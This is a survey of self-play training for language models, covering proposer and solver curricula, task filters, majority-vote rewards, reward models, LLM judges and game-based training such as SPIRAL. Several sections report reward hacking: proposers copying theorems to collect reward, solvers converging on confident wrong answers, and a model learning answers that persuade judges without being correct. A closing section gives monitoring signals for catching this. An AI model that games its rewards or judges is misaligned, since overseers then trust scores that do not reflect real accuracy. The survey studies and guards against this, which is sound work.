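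Other systems steer the proposer towards neglected material. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) gives the proposer a higher reward for questions on rarely visited topics, provided the solver's answers agree between 50% and 90% of the time. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to look for recurring causes of the solver's mistakes and prompt the proposer to write questions that target them. This method averaged 72.3 on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 67.8 for R-Zero.

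### Paying for the solver's progress

A more direct remedy is to reward the proposer according to how much the solver improves on a set of hard problems after practising on the proposed ones, as Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) do in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. Under this rule, the proposer would earn nothing on average for random tests, or for endless multiplication unless it helped the solver with the hard problems.

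Measuring progress this way takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* reimplemented SOAR, which uses this method, and found that each step required 16 separate training runs. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours and left the model worse at coding than it was at the start. This is weak evidence against SOAR, because it comes from a single run that had to depart from the original recipe in five ways.

CompassPlay's gradient reward estimates the benefit of a problem without training on it. In a test with Absolute Zero's code puzzles, the reference problems were 32 mathematics questions that the proposer never saw. The table gives average scores late in a run of 200 steps.

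| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver trains) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Rewarding the problem-setter for suitably difficult problems helped a little with coding and not at all with mathematics, which suggests that suitable difficulty is a poor proxy for usefulness. The gradient reward did better on both, but its lead in mathematics was about as large as the variation between its three runs. It also makes each training step slower. The two rewards performed equally well after 60 hours of processor time, and the gradient reward did better only after that.

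In a test on the theorems that Bailey and colleagues had used, CompassPlay's proposer learned to copy its source material. Its task was to write variations on theorems the solver had already proved. The reward was meant to measure teaching, and it used the solver's proof of the original theorem as the reference. The surest way to match that proof's gradient was to propose the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near copies, many with only the names changed.

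Multiplying the reward by a novelty score cut the copying to below 0.5%. With that change, CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as training with the difficulty reward did in 150, and used 40% less processor time. By iteration 150, however, it led by only 2,031 theorems to 2,010, and each method was run only once. Novelty was not enough to make a theorem useful, since rewarding it alone did worse than rewarding difficulty.

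### How long the repairs last

| Repair | Type of problem | Longest run | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | Theorems, with a proof checker | About 200 rounds | Problems still clear and relevant, solver still improving |
| CompassPlay with novelty | Theorems, with a proof checker | 150 iterations | Small lead over the difficulty reward |
| CompassPlay | Code puzzles, run in Python | 200 steps | Ahead of the difficulty reward |
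| R-Quest | Mathematics in words, no verifier | 10 rounds | Best score in the last round |
| R-Diverse | Mathematics in words, no verifier | 5 rounds | Best score in the last round |

Rounds differ in length between systems, so the table can't be used to rank the repairs. The evidence that a repair lasts is strongest for the Guide, because the same run drifted without it. Among systems without a verifier, R-Quest has the longest record, but it covers only ten rounds on one model.

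R-Quest and the Guide both depend on outside judgement about what makes a good problem. R-Quest's solver learned from a much stronger model to recognise invalid questions. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions by reading the proposer's output during a long trial run and adding a rule whenever they noticed a new flaw. They expect that a Guide that does not learn will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of problem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour the kinds of problems that soon led to a proof of the target theorem.

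## Checking answers and filtering tasks

Training requires a way to decide which answers are right, regardless of who chooses the problems. In Go, the rules determine the winner exactly and with almost no computation. Language-model developers use four substitutes: a verifier such as a Python interpreter, a majority vote among the model's own answers, a reward model, or a judge, which is usually another language model.

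*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes external rewards from intrinsic ones. A verifier's reward is external, and a proof checker is as reliable for a strong model's proofs as for a weak one's. A majority vote is intrinsic because it comes from the model's own answers, so it changes as the model does. Reward models and judges usually stay fixed during training, but they make mistakes that the model can learn to exploit.

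A verifier can only check tasks that have a definite answer, so systems such as Absolute Zero use a task filter, a rule for choosing which of the proposer's tasks the solver may train on.

### Training with and without a task filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the filter or the reward matters more for keeping self-play stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on tasks like Absolute Zero's deduction puzzles, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. The filter let a task into training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. Without it, any response in the right format got in.

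Pu and colleagues also varied the rewards. The solver earned either 1 point for matching Python's real output or a self-consistency reward, equal to the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. They ran seven of the eight possible combinations.

| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, twin task |
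|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

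Accuracy in Python rose from 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 with the filter, but without it fell below 0.01 whatever the rewards. Rewarding agreement instead of truth lowered accuracy by only 0.04 as long as the filter was on.

Without the filter, even a solver rewarded for matching Python's real output could collapse. The proposer began to write programs whose output depends on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on a random setting that changes from run to run. Nobody can reliably predict such outputs from the code, so the solver could learn very little from the reward.

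To test whether Python itself caused the collapse, the researchers repeated the experiment in an invented language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. A collapse in this language can't be explained by the model's prior knowledge of Python, ambiguous outputs or unreliable execution. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so the training process itself must be responsible. Solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting level, because the language already guarantees the clear answers the filter is meant to ensure.

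The twin task is better evidence about collapse than about learning. Each score comes from 150 problems, so the standard error is about 0.04, and the gains with the filter were only 0.07 to 0.10. One unfiltered run scored 0.58, hardly different from the 0.60 of one filtered run.

### Why agreement is easiest to reward on ambiguous tasks

With a self-consistency reward, bad tasks can earn high rewards and so have a large effect on training. Suppose a program has a clear output, and ten of the solver's 16 attempts get it right while the other six make six different mistakes. The ten earn 10/16 each and the six earn 1/16 each, for an average of 0.41. Now suppose a second program's output depends on a random setting, so the solver can't work it out by reasoning. If the solver habitually gives one stock answer to such programs, all 16 attempts agree and each earns 1. Any shared habit is enough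 to earn full reward on the second program, while the first requires either skill or a shared mistake.

Training strengthens whichever answer is already the most common. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer, and β the weight of the KL penalty. He and colleagues show that if the model trained on one vote until it had nothing more to gain, the share would become

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

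With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one vote, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real training steps move the percentage in the same direction, but not as far. The formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is correct.

Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy on its training tasks from its self-consistency reward. Without the filter, the gap reached almost 1 within about 200 steps, so the attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. Every attempt then earns the same reward, so learning stops.

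The collapse was faster when the proposer's reward used Python's real output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They think a proposer rewarded this way writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts settle on a single answer sooner. That is hard to reconcile with their point that agreement comes most easily on ambiguous tasks. The finding also rests on one pair of runs that both ended near zero. On the twin task, the solver whose proposer was rewarded using real output finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. Still, on both tasks, using real output in the proposer's reward didn't protect a solver rewarded only for agreement.

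### How strict the filter has to be

Pu and colleagues then made the filter leak by admitting a fixed share of the tasks it should have rejected. In these runs, neither reward used the real output. With no leak, the gap between reward and true accuracy during training was 0.16. A 5% leak raised the gap to 0.44, but accuracy on new problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was 0.651 with a 20% leak and 0.004 with a 40% leak.

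This failure did not show up in a broader average that included other kinds of problems. With the 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It fell below its starting value only when the leak reached 70%.

In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. It was also unexpectedly much lower than in the run that leaked 5% from the start, so chance differences between runs may be large.

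A strict filter can leave the solver with too few tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the stored ones. Loosening the filter didn't help, because the shortage came mainly from a lack of tasks of suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

These results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, trained in runs of at most 700 steps on small puzzles that a program can screen. They may not carry over to larger models or longer runs. No program can filter mathematics questions written in words, such as R-Zero's.

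### How long agreement works on clear problems

A strict filter may also not be enough in the long run. A study by He and colleagues used majority votes to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 prepared mathematics problems with known answers. At first, the model did at least as well as one trained on the correct answers. Then its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the decline, since the problems had known answers. The researchers tuned four training settings for each of five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every version eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after around 1,000 steps.

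The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding certainty about each token led to repetitive text, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail.

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right in only three cases. In the other 22, it made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Intrinsic rewards therefore help where the model's preferred answer is usually correct and do harm where it isn't.

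Small training sets are an exception. The model didn't collapse within 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. He and colleagues think a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. They recommend such rewards for test-time training, in which a model adapts to the few problems it is about to be tested on. In one run, the model's scores on two mathematics competitions rose even though almost all the majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong, so a better benchmark score doesn't show that the answers used in training were correct.

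The speed of the collapse may help developers choose a starting model. Among seven models, those that lasted longest under majority voting also gained most from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers, and testing for collapse used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The paper defines collapse as the point where less than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, so the test requires correct answers, although the paper describes it as needing none.

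*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) changed R-Zero's reward so that the proposer earned more when three solvers, one of them from a different model family, gave conflicting answers. The average score on three sets of competition problems was 1.34 points higher than R-Zero's. But the experiment covered only one round, the proposer had an extra round of training, and the solver still learned from majority answers.

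### Open-ended tasks and reward models

A request for a short story has no correct answer to vote on. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used a reward model for such tasks. Working mainly at Meta, they set up a game between a proposer P and a solver S with the objective

min over P, max over S, of E[R(q, a)]

Here q is the proposer's request, a is the solver's answer, R is the score from the reward model and E is the average. The solver is trained to raise the score and the proposer to lower it. The solver answers each request several times, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the average score of those answers is low. One model plays both roles, and a KL penalty discourages the proposer from writing meaningless text.

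This game is zero-sum, but it can favour unreasonable requests and answers that merely score well. After 1,000 rounds, one request was for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when that was clearly unhelpful.

Kuba and colleagues responded by adding a quality score. A fixed copy of the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, with points for a clear request and a useful, well-written answer. Both players receive this score, so both gain from sensible exchanges and the game is no longer zero-sum. The researchers report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. They also switched to a different reward model for their main results, because higher scores from the earlier one had not improved performance on the AlpacaEval benchmark.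 It is therefore unclear how much the quality score contributed by itself.

The method was tested on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GPT-4o comparing the trained model's answers with the original's. An unchanged model would win only a third of these comparisons, because some end in ties.

| Training | Win rate from the original model | Win rate after training on data first |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on existing requests | 40.9% | 40.9% (starting point) |
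| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-play did about as well as training on existing requests, and self-play with the quality score added a small improvement when it followed that training. The win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on one set of conversational requests, but results got worse on a set of typical chatbot queries. The method is data-free only in that nobody supplied the requests, since the reward model had been trained on a large collection of preferences.

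### Judges that see no correct answer

A judge can be exploited on questions that have a correct answer if it isn't given that answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics questions, judge its own answers and train to favour those it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou also used a program to compare the answers with the correct ones, but didn't give the results to the judge or use them in training. Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate no longer outpaced accuracy.

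Accuracy was so low because Zhou had told the model to answer without its usual reasoning. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the gap can be largest when a weak model attempts a hard task. When the model could reason first, its accuracy was at least 76% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. But the gap can also be large when a model reasons normally. On recent programming problems, a smaller model solved about 30% with normal reasoning. When the judge chose the program it rated best from 16 per problem, the pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 59 points, compared with 20 points for a single program.

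Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers after self-play. The rate rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model and from 48% to 57% for a Llama model. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to accept an answer still let through 65% of the wrong ones, averaged over three runs. After training against all three judges at once, a larger Qwen model that was not among them accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. When Gemma was the model being trained, however, such exploitation appeared in only three of five runs.

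The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to solve the problem first. When Zhou only told it to recompute the answer, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the other answer. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, so it had evidently been relying on the answer it was shown. Another version hid the answer until the judge had solved the problem and used the verdict as the training reward. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed flat despite the sound reward.

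This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and doesn't share the model's mistakes. On the programming problems, solving first helped larger judges but made the smallest one less reliable. The remedy also needs answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out essays and advice. Debate is another approach, in which a second model points out mistakes to the judge.

### Documents, hints and trained judges

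*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes answers from documents. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 and writes a question whose answer comes from it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. This gives the proposer information that the solver lacks, unlike in R-Zero, and each new passage supplies new material. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's eight attempts succeed.

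SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8% to 44.9%, and it beat R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four models tested. The proposer and solver both improved during training. The proposer's questions became harder, reducing a fixed early solver's success rate from 55% to 35%, and the solver's success rate on a fixed early proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85%.

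A document is still a weaker check than a verifier. The proposer can misread the passage or ask something that makes no sense without it, and the system checks only the question's format. Guessing is another problem, since many questions offer four options. By the paper's formula, a question on which the solver can only guess would earn the proposer about 0.68 out of 1 on average.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a verifier or a judge. The proposer writes a request and a hint, and the solver first answers without the hint. The proposer's reward, before penalties for long hints and repetition, is

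δ = average over tokens of [log p(token | request) − log p(token | request, hint)]

The quantity δ measures how much less likely the hint makes the solver's original answer. If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is 0.69. The solver also answers with the hint, then trains to prefer that answer to its original one. The system uses only the half of the answer pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a very large δ may mean that the hint revealed the answer.

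δ measures only how much a hint changes an answer, so a misleading hint can score as high as a useful one. The paper's guarantee of improvement assumes that the hinted answers are usually better. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose only from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge, a reward model, alongside the proposer and solver. If the judge chose its own training examples, it might reinforce its biases, so the system ranks the two answers in each training pair by how they were produced. It counts the solver's answer as better than the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. It also counts an answer assembled from solutions to subtasks as better than one written in a single attempt.

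The researchers checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. It agreed with the first kind of ranking 87.9% of the time at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the second kind only 21.1% of the time in the first round, and more than half the time only from the fourth round on. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds, so Claude agreed with only about 55% of its first-round examples.

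Even so, Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving for all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. The table gives each system's best average on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

| System | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

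J-Zero achieved most of its improvement with a fixed judge, a ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters that the other two systems did not have. Training the judge added 1.66 points on checkable tasks and 4.44 on open-ended ones. Other model judges produced the open-ended scores, so Zhou's warning about convincing answers may apply to them, but that problem can't explain the gains on checkable tasks. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, J-Zero gained only 1.89 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones.

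### Signs to monitor

The most useful sign is the gap between the training reward and accuracy on problems with known answers. The developer scores the model's current answers to these problems with both the training reward and an exact check, and keeps the results of the exact check out of training. Zhou used 128 questions for some of these audits and 1,319 for others. At 20% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 128 questions and 1.1 with 1,319, so the smaller set can detect a large gap but not one that is just starting to open.

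The trend in the gap matters more than its level. In the filter experiments, the gap was 0.16 in a healthy run and rose to 0.44 with a leak far too small to affect accuracy on new problems. The gap must also be measured on problems from outside the loop, because if the reward already compares answers with Python's real output, there is no gap on the proposer's own tasks, even when those tasks have become worthless.

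Researchers should track scores separately for each type of problem, because a broad average can hide a collapse in the skill being trained. Tracking the share of proposed tasks that enter training also helps. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, a very low share accompanied stagnation, and the share rose only in runs that had already collapsed.

Very short or repetitive answers can show that the model is exploiting the reward. A loss of variety is harder to interpret because variety also falls during the early gains, and because the models with the most varied output collapsed soonest in He and colleagues' comparison.

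Developers need to test a judge regularly on wrong answers from the latest version of the model. A fixed set of old mistakes would miss the problem Zhou found, in which the judge stayed the same while the mistakes became more convincing. For open-ended tasks, developers can track whether answers meet requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, and ask people to compare answers from different stages of training without telling them which is which.

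## Training on word, card and board games

Training on games with fixed rules avoids the problem of checking answers, because a short program can determine the winner. Skill at simple games such as tic-tac-toe has little practical use, however. Most researchers who train on such games want the model to get better at mathematics and other reasoning, so they test it mainly on benchmarks unrelated to the games.

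### Adversarial Taboo

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, made an early attempt with a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it, tries to get the defender to say it. If the word is "conversation", the attacker might ask what makes a good dinner party. The defender loses by saying the word unknowingly, but can announce a guess at any time, winning if the guess is right and losing if it is wrong. If neither happens within five turns, the game is a tie.

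Their method, SPAG, depended on a stronger model, GPT-4, because the two open models in the experiment, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, could not reliably follow the rules. The open models first learned to imitate GPT-4, which had played both sides of one game for each of about 30,000 common words. Each model then played a copy of itself and learned offline, from a stored batch of those games. It learned only from the winners' moves, because penalising the losers' moves made training unstable. Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds of self-play and training, mixing in general instruction examples so that the models would keep their other abilities.

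LLaMA-2's average on eight benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after it imitated GPT-4, and to 52.6 after three rounds of self-play. Baichuan-2's average rose from 54.2 to 55.5 and then to 56.8 after the same steps. Some of the later gain came from training on instruction examples rather than from the game. After imitating GPT-4, LLaMA-2 reached 51.2 when it trained only on those examples, compared with 51.7 after one round of self-play.

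The choice of game also mattered. Cheng and colleagues tried self-play on two guessing games where the players don't compete, 20 Questions and Guess My City. LLaMA-2 then scored 47.8 and 48.8, below its starting score. They attribute Taboo's advantage to competition between the players, but Taboo also covered a much wider range of topics than Guess My City, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

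### How SPIRAL trains

In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues train the model on games it has just played, without the GPT-4 games or the stored data. The model learns from losses as well as wins. One network plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which player it is. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move.

It plays three games. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board. Kuhn poker uses a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card, the third stays hidden, and the players can bet, call or fold. In the negotiation game, the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, whose values differ between the two players. A trade can benefit both, but the reward depends only on who wins, so this game is also zero-sum. In all three games, a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

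One role often has an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each role in each game, in which every new result has a weight of 5%. It trains on the difference between the result R and that average:

A = R − b

Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses 40%, for an average return of 0.2. Subtracting that average, a win counts 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a loss −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. The second player's average is −0.2, so its losses count −0.8 and its wins 1.2, and the model learns more from a win in this weaker position than from a win as first player.

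Without this baseline, the first player's moves would earn a positive reward on average because that player has the advantage. Over enough games this would make no difference, since every move would get the same boost. In a small batch, however, only the moves the model tried would get the boost, which would add noise to training.

When Liu and colleagues removed the baseline, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, often just a move such as "bet", and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% around step 150. With the baseline, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and scores rose.

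Liu and colleagues attribute the shrinking of the written reasoning to the noise, but in the example above the baseline reduces the average squared reward only from 1 to 0.96. Either the roles were much more unequal than in that example, or something else contributed. The reward depends only on the moves, and SPIRAL uses no KL penalty, so nothing kept the reasoning from shrinking further once it began to.

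Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) saw milder effects in *MARSHAL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Using one average for both roles lowered most scores, but the models could still play. Sharing the average even improved the tic-tac-toe model's results at its own game when it moved first. Separate averages mattered most in games where one role usually earns more than the other.

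### What the games added

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with imitation of 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
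| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Luck doesn't explain self-play's lead over imitation. Across three random seeds, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 with self-play and 39.6 with imitation, each give or take about half a point. Doubling the number of games used for imitation made no difference.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems with known answers raised the same model's average to 46.0, slightly more than the games did. Self-play on the games after that training raised it to about 48, so the model did not learn entirely the same things from the two kinds of training.

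Models that could already answer questions well gained far less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained to reason, gained 1.4. The published averages for Qwen3-4B-Instruct show a gain of 1.8 points, but the eight scores behind them give a gain of only 1.0.

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash than a player choosing moves at random. Its games against itself lasted an average of 1.7 moves, although tic-tac-toe takes at least five and a hand of Kuhn poker at least two, so many must have ended with an illegal move. After training, it won 59.5% of its matches against Gemini across six different games, while an instruction-trained model that had not practised them won 57.6%. These results suggest that the base models gained largely by learning to follow instructions and finish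 an answer.

The choice of opponent made a large difference to benchmark scores. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained only on Kuhn poker, self-play raised its benchmark average from 34.0 to 43.4, while training against a fixed opponent lowered it to 33.4 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29.6 with Mistral Small 3. The model won no games against Gemini early on, then 37.5% by step 128 and 62.5% by step 384. In self-play, its win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%.

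Liu and colleagues infer from the rising win rate that the model was exploiting Gemini's habits. The lower benchmark scores are stronger evidence of this, because a model that simply played better would also win more often. Yuan and colleagues found something similar when they trained models against fixed expert opponents. Their tic-tac-toe model was better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play version but worse at Connect Four. Their poker model scored exactly zero in every other game, which suggests that it could no longer produce valid moves in them.

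### Whether reasoning habits carry over to mathematics

Liu and colleagues think that games teach habits of reasoning that also help in mathematics. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 read samples of the model's reasoning from three stages of training and name the recurring patterns. GPT-4.1 then labelled these patterns in 290 games of Kuhn poker, mostly wins, and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows how often each pattern appeared late in training.

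| Pattern | Poker games | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected value | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising a pattern | 35% | 45% |

Liu and colleagues describe the first row as almost perfect transfer, but the percentages show only that a habit was about equally common in both settings, not that it came from the games. Working through cases is a standard method in mathematics, and the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics before it played any poker. The analysis also doesn't compare the model with one trained on something else, such as the one trained on 12,000 mathematics problems. If that model showed the same habits, the games would not be needed to explain them.

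The instructions to GPT-4.1 also assumed the conclusion, since they stated that patterns found in both domains "show transfer" and included a request to explain why some patterns transfer well.

Labelling reasoning as "pattern recognition" also doesn't show that it is sound. In the paper's poker example of this pattern, the model notes that its opponent held a king twice, and concludes that betting with a jack might exploit the opponent's aggressive calling. But the cards are dealt at random, so the two kings don't help predict the next hand, and betting with a jack, the lowest card, is a mistake against someone who calls too often. In a mathematics example, the model divides a question about the age of the universe into neat cases but answers it incorrectly.

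Nagar and Tan (2026) examined the inner workings of models rather than their written reasoning in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*. They trained three small models to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe, using ordinary reinforcement learning with answers from an exhaustive search. The trained models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, compared with at most 8% for the untrained ones.

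In the middle layers of the best model, training mainly strengthened the distinction between early and late positions, which the prompt already makes clear. Distinctions between strategic situations, such as whether the player must block a threat, stayed much weaker. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the matching move only about 57% of the time. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ, but training can evidently make a model play much better without reliably teaching it the ideas that its reasoning seems to use.

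Comparing models trained on different games is another way to look for specific skills. Liu and colleagues trained separate models on tic-tac-toe, poker and a negotiation game, expecting tic-tac-toe to teach spatial reasoning and poker to teach probability. When the models played each other at Pig Dice, a game of chance, the poker model won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation model 1.1%. Against Gemini, however, all three won between 97% and 99%. They also scored within three points of one another in two other unfamiliar games, Snake and a game of deception. Most of the skills they carried over therefore seem to be general, such as reading the rules and making legal moves.

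### Tests by other researchers

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The score on Minerva Math rose from about 24% to 42%, close to the original result. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, it fell from 50% to 45%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42% to 62%. The drop is only two problems, and the run used about 30 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 200 in the original. The result is weak evidence against SPIRAL, but it shows that the gain is not guaranteed.

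Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning reinforces rules of thumb such as "a king beats a queen" just as much as methods that are useful elsewhere. They had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in a sample of the games from each batch, gave the other games the batch's average rating, and changed the training signal to

A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Here φ, between 0 and 1, measures how general the reasoning is, and ψ, between −1 and 1, measures whether it develops from turn to turn. If φ is 0.5, a win worth 0.8 counts as only 0.4. A loss shrinks in the same proportion, so φ makes the model learn less from game-specific reasoning without discouraging it. This version scored 60% on AMC-23 and beat the SPIRAL run on eight of nine benchmarks, but it lost one of SPIRAL's advantages because its training needed a judge.

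When Yuan and colleagues tested SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B, the model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 60.7 to 63.8. Almost all of the gain came from AMC-23 and from AQUA, a set of algebra word problems on which the score rose from 39.8% to 51.2%. Without game training, the model scored 80.7% on AQUA as part of a debate system, so its 39.8% when working alone may have had more to do with how it presented its answers than with its algebra. In the debate system and in a cooperative one, SPIRAL's advantage over the model without game training was about one point.

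*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a game about mathematics. A model solved problems with known answers and then responded to a critic, which tried to talk it out of correct solutions and pointed out the mistakes in wrong ones. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the MATH500 benchmark had risen from 49.4% to 51.7%. SPIRAL's unrelated games raised the same model's score from 46.4% to 49.8%. The test settings differed, but the similar gains suggest that the subject of the game was not what limited this model's improvement.

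### Generating new games

SPIRAL has only three hand-written games, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write more. One model describes a game and another programs it inside a template based on one of SPIRAL's games. The template's code for awarding rewards and hiding information is fixed, so the programming model can't break it.

A game that runs without errors may still not follow its description. Li and colleagues therefore had a model from a different family write a second version of each game from the same description. They played both versions with the same random seeds and moves, and rejected the game if the results ever differed. Other tests checked that games end, that hidden information stays hidden and that no game duplicates another. This produced 26 new games. Adding the original three and varying the rules, board sizes and notation brought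 the total to 336 variants.

Training has two stages. The model first imitates Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then trains through its own self-play. The second stage needed a new baseline, because SPIRAL's running averages go out of date when hundreds of variants each come up only occasionally. The new one, called CRAB, is

b = (K × y + κ × m) / (K + κ)

Here y is the average result of the K other games in the batch with the same rules, size and role. The estimate m comes from a simple model that uses all the earlier games to predict results from those same features. The main runs set κ to 4 and played each selected game five times, so K was usually 4, which gives y and m equal weight. With equal weights, if y is 0.5 and m is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how good the player's position was before each move.

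The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 13 benchmarks, which was 45.5 before training.

| Training material | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| GameSmith games, SPIRAL's baseline | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| GameSmith games, CRAB | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8 | Not tested |
| GameSmith games, moves without reasoning | 28.8 | Not tested |

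Of the 19.4 points gained with CRAB, 17 came from imitating a model eight times as large and only 2.4 from self-play. The imitation depended on the larger model's written reasoning, since copying its moves alone made the student much worse. It mattered less whether the reasoning was about games or other problems, as the results were within two points of each other. With the same number of recorded games, increasing the variety from four families of games to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

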